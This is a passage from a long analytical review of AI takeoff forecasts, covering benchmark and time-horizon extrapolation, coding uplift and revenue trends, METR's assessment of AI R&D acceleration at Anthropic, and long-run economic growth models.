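|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Using an intermediate measure reduced the error of forecasts based on release date by up to a third, but using the Elo rating made forecasts based on compute much worse. The choice of quantity therefore mattered even for short-term forecasts. The tests covered only short horizons, in some cases two months, and few leading models, so they can't show which method works best over several years.

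Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on release date and Elo rating because both were public for nearly every leading model. They made one forecast for a simple agent and another for the best agents anyone had built. With the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, their simple agent solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public one solved 62%. The next table compares their predictions for January 2026 with the best scores at the end of 2025. It also includes the median predictions from AI Digest's survey of 421 people, which Epoch AI helped to analyse.

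| Benchmark | Simple agent | Best agent | Survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The best-agent forecast was 6 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low for Cybench. Under that forecast, SWE-bench Verified scores would reach 90% around March 2026. *AI R&D Automation*, an unsigned summary of benchmark results, lists 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

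The largest miss was on RE-Bench, the benchmark closest to AI research. Pimpale and colleagues expected AI to match the expert score of 1 around December 2026, but it did so at least a year earlier. Their 95% interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, included the true date. They had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because almost all the models in their data came from before reasoning models became common. They also had no data from highly optimised agents for RE-Bench. The survey respondents, who could take recent news into account, came much closer.

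### A straight line and an exponential

On a graph, the ECI climbs in a nearly straight line, while time horizons shoot upwards. The first graph seems to show steady improvement and the second an explosion, but they describe many of the same models. A formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* connects them, using the paper's own capability units:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

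Each added unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by 40. Steady growth of 0.55 units a year therefore multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 a year, doubling it every 4.1 months, whereas the paper's main text gives a doubling time of roughly five months.

Suppose two forecasters start from GPT-5 in August 2025 and estimate how long AI will take to reach a time horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year. The first uses capability units. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, and the formula converts 2,000 hours into 4.41, so AI must gain 1.76 units. At 0.55 units a year, that takes 3.2 years. The second forecaster uses time horizons. The formula gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours, so the time horizon must grow 663-fold, which is 9.4 doublings. At 4.1 months per doubling, that also takes 3.2 years.

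Both forecasters get October 2028 because they converted the threshold and the trend along with the starting point. The conversion also doesn't change the length of a takeoff, which is the time between two such dates.

Assuming a different simple trend changes the date. According to the formula, the time horizon grew by about 157 minutes in the year before GPT-5. At that yearly increase, it would take more than 700 years to reach 2,000 hours. Nobody defends that forecast, but it also uses a straight line, and it fits the data badly only because the data have followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

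A more realistic disagreement is about whether the time horizon will grow superexponentially. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the time horizon reaches 2,000 hours in 2.1 years instead of 3.2. Under the same formula, capability must also accelerate, and by the end it grows more than twice as fast as it does now. A forecaster can expect linear growth in capability and superexponential growth in the time horizon only if they expect the formula to stop working, for instance because AI at some finite level of capability could do tasks of any length. The dispute is then about that level, which the choice of scale can't settle.

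### Converting index points

The conversion to time horizons is fairly accurate for current models. The researchers fitted it to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and checked it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. It puts GPT-5's time horizon about a third above METR's measurement of two hours and 17 minutes, an error of less than half a doubling. One doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about five points on the published index.

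Forecasts use the formula far outside this range, at a threshold of 2,000 hours. METR can measure reliably only up to 16 hours, so nobody can yet check whether the relationship holds at the threshold.

The unit of time can cause confusion. The paper forecasts a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, but the formula gives about 1,900 hours for the predicted capability of 4.4, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The published 17 weeks matches the formula only with 168-hour weeks and a capability nearer 4.5. A reader who took it to mean working weeks would underestimate the forecast time horizon by about two doublings, or eight months of progress.

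Converting capability into effective compute is less certain. Like Whitfill and colleagues, the researchers compared models within families, using three families of Meta's Llama models. On average, ten times as much training compute added 0.39 units of capability, or about ten index points. Growth of 0.55 units a year therefore corresponds to 1.4 powers of ten of effective compute a year.

Model families vary widely around that average. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.46 units in the Llama 2 family but only 0.28 in Llama 3.1, so the same growth in capability could correspond to between 1.2 and 2.0 powers of ten of effective compute a year. At those rates, effective compute would cross Davidson's gap of four powers of ten in 2.0 to 3.4 years, even without feedback from automated research. The estimate of algorithmic progress is even less precise. Its central value is a sixfold fall each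 year in the compute needed for a given capability, with a range from no improvement to a 50-fold fall.

Each family contained only four models. The method also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, but the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of the run. Effective compute also depends on the capability scale, because researchers must decide when two models are equally capable before they can measure how much compute an algorithm saves. A different set of benchmarks could change that measurement.

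Together, the two conversions imply that 1% more training compute lengthens the time horizon by 0.62%, whereas Whitfill and colleagues estimated 0.454%. A 1,000-fold increase in compute multiplies the time horizon by 72 under the first figure and by 23 under the second, a difference of more than one and a half doublings.

### Whether capability has a natural scale

Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that neither graph measures capability itself. To say how fast AI is improving, people need a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature. A test score can show that one model is better at mathematics than another, but a model that gets six questions right out of ten isn't 50% better at mathematics than one that gets four.

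The relationship between scores and usefulness also varies by task. An autopilot that works 99% of the time may be useless, so almost all its value comes from the last fraction of a percent. For scientific breakthroughs, even a 1% success rate could transform the world, and further gains would matter less.

Time horizons have a true zero and natural units, but Lewis pointed out that treating them as amounts of capability leads to absurd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so the 426-minute gain from a single update would be a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. He argues that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so exponential growth in time horizons may reflect a steady rise in ability. This supports using a logarithmic scale, though it doesn't show that equal steps on that scale are equal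 steps in capability.

The ECI assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same kind of S-curve. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the data equally well but would space the models somewhat differently. Lewis considered this a minor problem, because even plotting the models' ranks instead of their index values gives a similar graph. He was more concerned that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models of their time. If the tests change along with the models, a bend in the index may come from changes in the tests.

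This might explain the acceleration of 2024. Many new benchmarks tested reasoning just as companies were releasing reasoning models, and benchmarks published since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. METR's original task set also combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the time horizon trend steepened near the point where the two sets meet. If both accelerations have this cause, the index and the time horizon don't independently confirm each other. Lewis called his evidence far from conclusive, because a real acceleration could have produced the same data. The index also estimates each benchmark's slope separately, so steeper benchmarks distort it only if its assumed curve is wrong.

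This argument weakens claims about pace, such as the claim that progress doubled in speed in 2024, more than it weakens forecast dates. A date requires a threshold and a trend that continues, and a trend on an arbitrary scale can still be reliable. But if changes in the tests helped keep the line straight, the forecaster has less reason to expect it to stay straight. As for the threshold, Lewis noted that Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project all extrapolate a measure to a value that supposedly marks a transformation, so the link between the measure and what people care about depends entirely on that value.

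Some replies questioned how demanding the standard was. One commenter observed that even temperature has no obviously correct scale, since cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Scientists handle this by choosing a concrete outcome and checking which measurements predict it, and the commenter recommended doing the same with narrower questions about AI. Another was confident that the ECI and time horizons measure the same thing in different units. A third, who runs a panel that estimates how close AI is to a defined threshold, conceded that choosing the threshold raises the same problem.

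Lewis thought economic measures were the least bad option, because a dollar of revenue or a lost job matters in its own right. One commenter replied that almost everyone who works on these metrics already agrees about their limits, and that revenue is a fairly good measure. The commenter added that Anthropic's revenue will equal the rest of the world's output in about three years if its trend continues.

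## Research speed-up and revenue inside AI companies

AI companies know how much faster their staff work with AI and how much customers pay for it, and both measures bear more directly on takeoff than test scores do. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began forecasting from both. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the change to the time horizon's uncertain threshold and disputed curve. Each author now weights three methods, based on the time horizon, coding uplift and revenue, and the model combines the results.

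### Extrapolating coding uplift

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1, which is the part that AI contributes. They assume that this part grows exponentially, which allows the same kind of formula as for time horizons:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

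Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus 1, must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so an Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028, counting from August 2026. The table shows how changing one of the three estimates moves that date.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Doublings needed | Months | Date |
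|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The forecast depends least on the required uplift. The full AI Futures Model sets it at 32, which Kokotajlo thought was a little too high, but using that number adds less than four months to the forecast. His candidate thresholds for the time horizon, by contrast, were about ten doublings apart. The group prefers to extrapolate uplift mainly because the choice of threshold matters less, and also because it expects the uplift trend to stay closer to an exponential.

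The present uplift matters much more but is hard to measure. The value of 1.04 comes from a METR experiment, and the value of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. The two values lead to dates more than two and a half years apart.

The doubling time also comes largely from staff surveys. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25, then 4 seven months later. AI's contribution, the uplift minus 1, therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Because the second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, the forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt had the impression that growth was slower.

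This estimate of the doubling time can be right even if staff exaggerate. If they always overstate AI's contribution threefold, the true uplift in April was 2 instead of 4, but the doubling time is the same. The estimate is wrong only if the degree of exaggeration has changed over time.

The full model uses the present uplift and its doubling time, instead of the time horizon, to determine how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. It also makes uplift accelerate as AI approaches the last coding tasks that people still do better. Its results are similar to those of the three-number version, and all three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates.

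### What staff report and what METR measured

Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 for present uplift is a compromise between conflicting sources. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that in February 2026, the median estimate among researchers at Anthropic was that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. Two months later, the geometric mean of their estimates for Mythos Preview was 4.

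In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt worked out what a figure of 4 would mean. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its current AI assistance and having no AI assistance but technical employees who did four hours of work in every hour. That work includes meetings, reading and thinking as well as programming. Greenblatt considered this very unlikely, and Todd reports Greenblatt's own estimate as about 1.6.

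METR (2026) also criticized the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

Controlled experiments have found much smaller effects. METR (2026) randomly assigned which tasks open-source developers could use AI for. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. In a later study, developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. These are speed-ups of 1.22x and 1.04x, but both confidence intervals include no effect.

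The later results are probably too low. Developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part in a study that might forbid them to use it, and some tasks were missing from the experiment for similar reasons. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher among the missing developers and tasks, but it can't say how much higher. The experiments also used older models than Anthropic's staff had in 2026. They are good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, but only weakly indicate how much it now speeds up work at a leading company.

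The disagreement is partly about what people mean by "more productive". In a survey by METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the value of their work rose by a median factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. AI makes it easier to do tasks that were not worth doing before, so doing them faster adds little value.

The same respondents put the increase in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and they expected 2.5-fold for March 2027. AI's contribution, the amount above 1, had therefore more than tripled in a year, doubling about every seven months, but they expected it to grow by only half over the next year. If it doubled every five months, as Kokotajlo assumed for coding uplift, the increase for March 2027 would be more than sixfold. People may be bad at anticipating exponential growth, but some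 of those whose self-reports could be used to support a short doubling time don't expect it to last.

### Revenue as a measure of capability

Revenue is much easier to measure than uplift. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. A company that pays for AI presumably gets something useful from it.

Lifland and colleagues fitted the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and scores were rising by about 15 points a year. They extended this curve to the revenue they expect a company to have when it first builds an Automated Coder.

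Suppose this requires 100 times the present revenue. If revenue keeps growing tenfold for every 15 points, the index must rise by 30 points, which takes two years at the current pace. If revenue grows only sixfold for every 15 points, the index must rise by about 39 points, which takes just over two and a half years. The forecasters expected such a slowdown. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters' central estimates of the current rate were between fivefold and sevenfold.

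Plotting revenue against capability instead of time lets a forecast account for changes in the pace of AI progress. But this approach assumes that capability drives revenue, which also depends on several other things.

Revenue also depends on how a company divides its computing power. If it moves chips from training new models to serving customers, it can sell more without improving its models, and its next model may come later. Margins and prices affect revenue too. When competition from open-weight models forces a company to cut its prices, revenue can fall while AI does the same amount of useful work. Scarcity pushes prices and revenue up instead. The price of renting chips used to fall by about 30% a year, but Todd found that it had risen by 30% in four months in early 2026.

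Changes in market share also complicate the revenue trend. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up partly because Anthropic made up more of the total, not only because demand for AI was accelerating. Todd wanted to see whether Anthropic would keep its pace once it had few customers left to win from OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, a rate of 81-fold a year, which he thought the supply of compute could not sustain.

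Forecasters who extrapolate revenue also have to guess the threshold, because an Automated Coder is defined by how a company writes its software, which doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of customer spending. They can at least measure current revenue reliably. Uplift has a clearer threshold, but its current value is hard to measure.

### More code, faster researchers and faster progress

Engineers can write far more code without getting much more research done, and faster research does not necessarily speed up model improvement by the same amount. Figures for these three speed-ups differ widely, and people often quote one as if it were another.

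The largest numbers are for code. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to convert this figure into a speed-up for researchers. He used a standard formula from economics:

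research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

The exponents reflect his assumption that researchers spent about half their time coding before AI. If code increases eightfold and AI does not help with anything else, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

If researchers produce eight times as much code, their overall output rises between 2.7- and 2.9-fold, whether or not coding can replace much of their other work. If the two kinds of work depend on each other, faster coding leads researchers to shift time to other tasks, so AI must speed up each hour of coding about 23-fold to produce that much code. If coding can replace much of the other work, researchers spend more time on it, and a fivefold speed-up is enough.

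The estimated speed-up depends much more on whether the new code is as good as the old. AI tends to write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first experiment, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long, near the middle of that range, the eightfold increase in code amounts to a 4.4-fold increase after adjusting for length, and the researchers' speed-up is 2.1. Nate Rush, a colleague who disagreed with Kwa, suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as long and that half of it might also have very little value, which would reduce the speed-up to about 1.6. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5.

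Progress in AI speeds up less than its researchers do, because they also need compute to test their ideas. Kwa cites a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to labour raised to the power of 0.55. Under this formula, a researcher speed-up of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace of research requires a researcher speed-up of 3.5. This is how Anthropic could say in April that AI was well short of doubling its progress while its staff reported being several times as productive. Some progress also comes from larger training runs, and speeding up researchers doesn't make those runs larger. Todd estimates that a labour speed-up of 1.6 makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

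### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these calculations start with workers and estimate the effect on progress, but METR has since looked at progress itself. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had eleven weeks of access to the company, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment and interviewed about fifteen employees. They studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems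 or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR's main public evidence was Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true ratio were near 1.3 or 3.

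The result depends partly on models that the public can't use. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. Including the most recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation hard to defend.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the Anthropic-only series could be the better guide. These explanations have very different implications for takeoff, and the published data aren't enough to choose between them.

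METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of that increase means AI alone would have raised it to roughly 1.7 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". METR found no clear bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further over the next year.

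Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Much of this material had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. Readers can therefore see some evidence that scores rose faster, but they must rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure.

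Other limitations are public. Anthropic's benchmarks are nearly saturated. They consist of tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, so progress on messier work may be faster or slower. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

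The assessment still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had estimated its own speed-up at 1.5 or more. METR also compared its findings with the risk report that Anthropic had issued in August, and said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

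### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour speed-up

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimated how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra's calculation starts with effective compute, whose growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. METR found that training compute had not accelerated, so better algorithms must account for all of the acceleration in effective compute. If the two used to contribute half a unit of progress a year each, and total progress doubled to two units while compute still added half a unit, algorithms must now add one and a half units, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to provide two-thirds of progress,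 they must now improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Next, she assumed that labour and compute for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × compute for experiments)

If AI does not increase the compute for experiments, labour must rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour.

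Cotra then allowed for diminishing returns, which set in sooner when progress is twice as fast. Companies are still hiring at roughly the old rate, so AI's contribution must keep growing to sustain that pace. She thought that after several months the labour speed-up might need to be about tenfold.

Cotra compares a tenfold research speed-up to a bubble in which every researcher experiences ten days while one passes outside. Having ten times as many researchers would usually speed up research by less, because people on a team have to coordinate. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much however many people it hired.

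The answer depends heavily on the inputs, as Cotra acknowledges. If progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, the first two steps give a labour speed-up of only 2.6 to 3.2 times. If progress has doubled in speed but labour counts for a third instead of a half, the required increase in labour is the cube of the algorithmic speed-up instead of the square, so algorithms that improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast require 16 to 27 times as much labour. These figures don't account for diminishing returns.

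Cotra found some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who said internal models sped up their work by a factor of about 12. But in April they had reported a factor of 4, while Greenblatt estimated 1.6. If he was right, they overstated the gain from AI fivefold (3 instead of 0.6). Correcting for the same exaggeration would reduce 12 to about 3.2, which is much lower than Cotra's estimate and fits an acceleration of 1.4 better than one of 2.

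A tenfold speed-up would also require AI to help with more than programming. Under Kwa's formula, coding help alone would make researchers ten times as fast only if they produced 100 times as much code, but Anthropic's code output in the second quarter was eight times the old level. Either AI is also contributing a great deal to work such as designing experiments and interpreting results, or the estimate is too high. METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions on its own. AI could still help extensively under human direction, but this finding makes the higher figures harder to believe.

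The forecast date depends heavily on the present speed-up. If coding uplift was already 10 in November 2026, AI's contribution would only need to grow from 9 to 19 to reach Kokotajlo's threshold. At five months per doubling, that would take about five and a half months, so an Automated Coder would arrive in April 2027 instead of May 2028.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

An Automated Coder could arrive soon without setting off a runaway acceleration, which requires each improvement in AI to lead to a larger one even if the company gets no more chips. Davidson, who now writes for the research organisation Forethought, divides this feedback into three stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, the added labour increases total research effort, and that effort makes AI more capable again.

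The loop accelerates if the strengths of its three stages multiply to more than 1. Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles research labour. With Cotra's square root, doubling labour adds half a doubling of research effort. If each doubling of effort then yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency, as Davidson estimated in 2023, the initial doubling of efficiency leads to a further 1 × 0.5 × 1.25, or about 0.63, of a doubling. The next round yields about 0.39, and the effect dies out unless the company adds chips or people. If each doubling of efficiency instead produced two doublings of labour, because better AI does better research as well as more of it, the product would be 1.25 and each round would be larger than the last.

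*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) considers what the assessment reveals about each stage. Davidson changed his mind most about the first stage. The research labour that AI provides seems to have grown very quickly, while the capabilities index rose by only about two years' worth of earlier progress. He had expected a gain of that size to produce much less labour.

He learned less about the second stage, where compute for experiments could hold research back. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that more labour barely helps unless compute accelerates with it. This result does not test the moderate view that Davidson finds plausible, in which compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. Researchers may also need larger training runs to find some algorithms, so with a fixed supply of compute they could run out of discoveries.

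His view of the third stage changed slightly. If some of the acceleration in late 2025 had causes other than additional research labour, a given amount of effort may have been producing more progress than he thought. Sceptics who accept that progress has sped up, but doubt that AI provided the labour, must conclude that research effort has become more productive, unless hiring or compute for experiments also accelerated. The loop is stronger if AI provided the labour or if research effort became more productive. Davidson considers a self-sustaining acceleration more likely than before but thinks that it "could still go either way."

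Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, had been much more sceptical in September. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimated that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. If a strength of 1 is just enough to sustain the loop, his estimate is between 0.1 and 0.2. Each gain would then lead to another only 10% to 20% as large, and all the later gains together would add between 11% and 25% to the first.

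Naam argued that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest and that progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration. Maintaining the present pace already takes exponentially growing resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Cotra's calculation relies on the same diminishing returns, but it implies that AI must be helping enormously if progress has doubled in speed while getting steadily harder.

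Naam could not take METR's findings into account because he published more than five weeks earlier. If METR is right, his claim that progress was not accelerating no longer holds, at least for Anthropic. His estimate of the loop's strength could still be right, because handing tasks to AI for the first time speeds up research even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself. A year of faster progress looks much the same whether or not the loop can sustain itself. Naam acknowledged that he could be wrong, since forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI, and he called for better data.

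Even a strong feedback loop takes time to complete. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time and shows that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If training each new model took three months, a company could complete the loop only four times a year, however large the gain each time, though progress could still be faster than exponential. In August, the AI Futures Project changed its model to include the training needed to put software improvements to use, and very fast takeoffs became less common in its simulations.

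## Economic output and growth models

An AI company's revenue can grow tenfold in a year without visibly changing the world economy. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, roughly 0.02% of the $100 trillion the world produces each year. Some takeoff forecasts are about world output. Cotra's milestone, for example, is a tenfold rise in the economic growth rate, to about 30% a year.

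There are two ways to make such a forecast. One extends the historical series for gross world product, the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. The other divides the economy into tasks, estimates how many AI can do, and calculates the effect on output. The results range from infinite output in 2047 to a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years.

### Ten thousand years of world output

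*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fits a growth model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In 1990 dollars, the series starts at $1.6 billion a year (four million people living on $400 each) and ends at $73.6 trillion. The early figures are rough, and scholars estimate them mainly from population because most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800.

Without its random part, the model is one equation:

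growth rate = *s* × *Y*ᴮ

*Y* is world output, *s* sets the general pace, and *B* is how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. Output grows exponentially at a constant rate if *B* is zero, and the growth rate rises with output if *B* is positive. Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55, so the growth rate doubles whenever output rises about 3.5-fold.

Economic growth has accelerated over the very long run. It first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred.

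Any positive *B* makes growth superexponential, so that output reaches infinity on a finite date, which is 2047 on Roodman's central curve. On that curve, the first doubling of output after 2019 takes nine years, the next takes six and the one after that takes four. Each doubling takes about a third less time than the last, compared with 10% less on the curve that Lifland and Jurkovic used for time horizons.

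History is less smooth than this, so Roodman added random shocks to the equation. Shocks also affect later growth. For example, a plague that shrinks the economy also makes it grow more slowly afterward. He simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point. Real output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, which is a good fit for a model with so few parameters. But the shocks could greatly change when an economy exploded. In a smaller batch of 20 simulations, one economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had not done so by 5000 CE.

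If the projection starts from 2019 instead, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of plus or minus 16 years. That range reflects uncertainty in estimating the median from the data. Individual futures vary more widely, and neither uncertainty accounts for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

### Why a larger economy might grow faster

The economic argument for a positive *B* is that any number of people can use the same idea at once, whereas only one crew can use a machine at a time. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output.

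If an economy doubles its workers and factories but not its technology, output doubles. If it doubles technology as well, each factory also produces twice as much, so output quadruples. The economy can then invest four times as much in the next round, which raises each input from two units to six and multiplies output by nine. Output has now grown from 1 to 4 to 36, and another round takes it to 1,764.

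In textbook growth models, technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does, so explosive growth does not occur. Roodman found that if investment in these models can improve technology as well as add factories and people, growth normally becomes explosive, even if new ideas become harder to find.

He does not expect infinite output, because the model assumes ideas spread instantly and real delays would keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. The model also ignores natural resources. In a related simulation, he added resources that economic activity depletes, and output shot up and then collapsed. He concluded that the world economy is less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, and that AI is the most plausible route to another explosion.

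### Where the curve misses

Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data up to each date and predicting the next figure. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th. The Industrial Revolution was therefore a bigger break than the model's random shocks can easily explain. All four figures since 1990 have been low in the predicted range. Over the past half-century, the world economy has grown more slowly and more steadily than the model predicts.

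The size of the miss follows from the equation, which implies a simple rule:

growth rate = 1 ÷ (*B* × years left until infinity)

In 2019, with 28 years left, this gives growth of 6.5% a year. World output had doubled since 2000, which is growth of 3.7% a year. The model overshoots because it derives growth from the size of the economy without using the recent growth rate.

The same rule can be used in reverse to estimate the date from the growth rate. If growth in 2019 was 3.7% and *B* is still 0.55, output reaches infinity almost 50 years later, in about 2069. If growth was 2.5%, the date is about 2092. These calculations ignore random shocks, and recent growth may be unusually slow. But the date moves by 22 to 45 years even though the extrapolated quantity and the kind of curve stay the same.

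Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, still puts the median at 2047. He contrasts it with what he calls a reasonable "inside view", in which growth settles at 2.5% a year or less because population growth slows and fewer countries have room to catch up with the richest. The two approaches will soon be easier to tell apart, because output doubles between 2019 and 2028 on Roodman's central curve, whereas at the pace of 2000–2019 it would double by 2038.

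An earlier forecast of this kind has failed. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and, apparently as a joke, predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 at 2.1% a year and has since halved.

### The feedback that stopped in 1880

Falling birth rates may also explain why Roodman's model overshoots. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) reviewed the economic case for annual growth above 30% before 2100. He argued that growth used to accelerate because of a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas.

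From about 1880, families in developed countries had fewer children as they became richer. Extra output then made people wealthier instead of more numerous, which broke the feedback loop between output and population. Growth in income per person in the leading economies stopped accelerating and has stayed at about 2% a year. Roodman's model doesn't include this change, so it still predicts acceleration.

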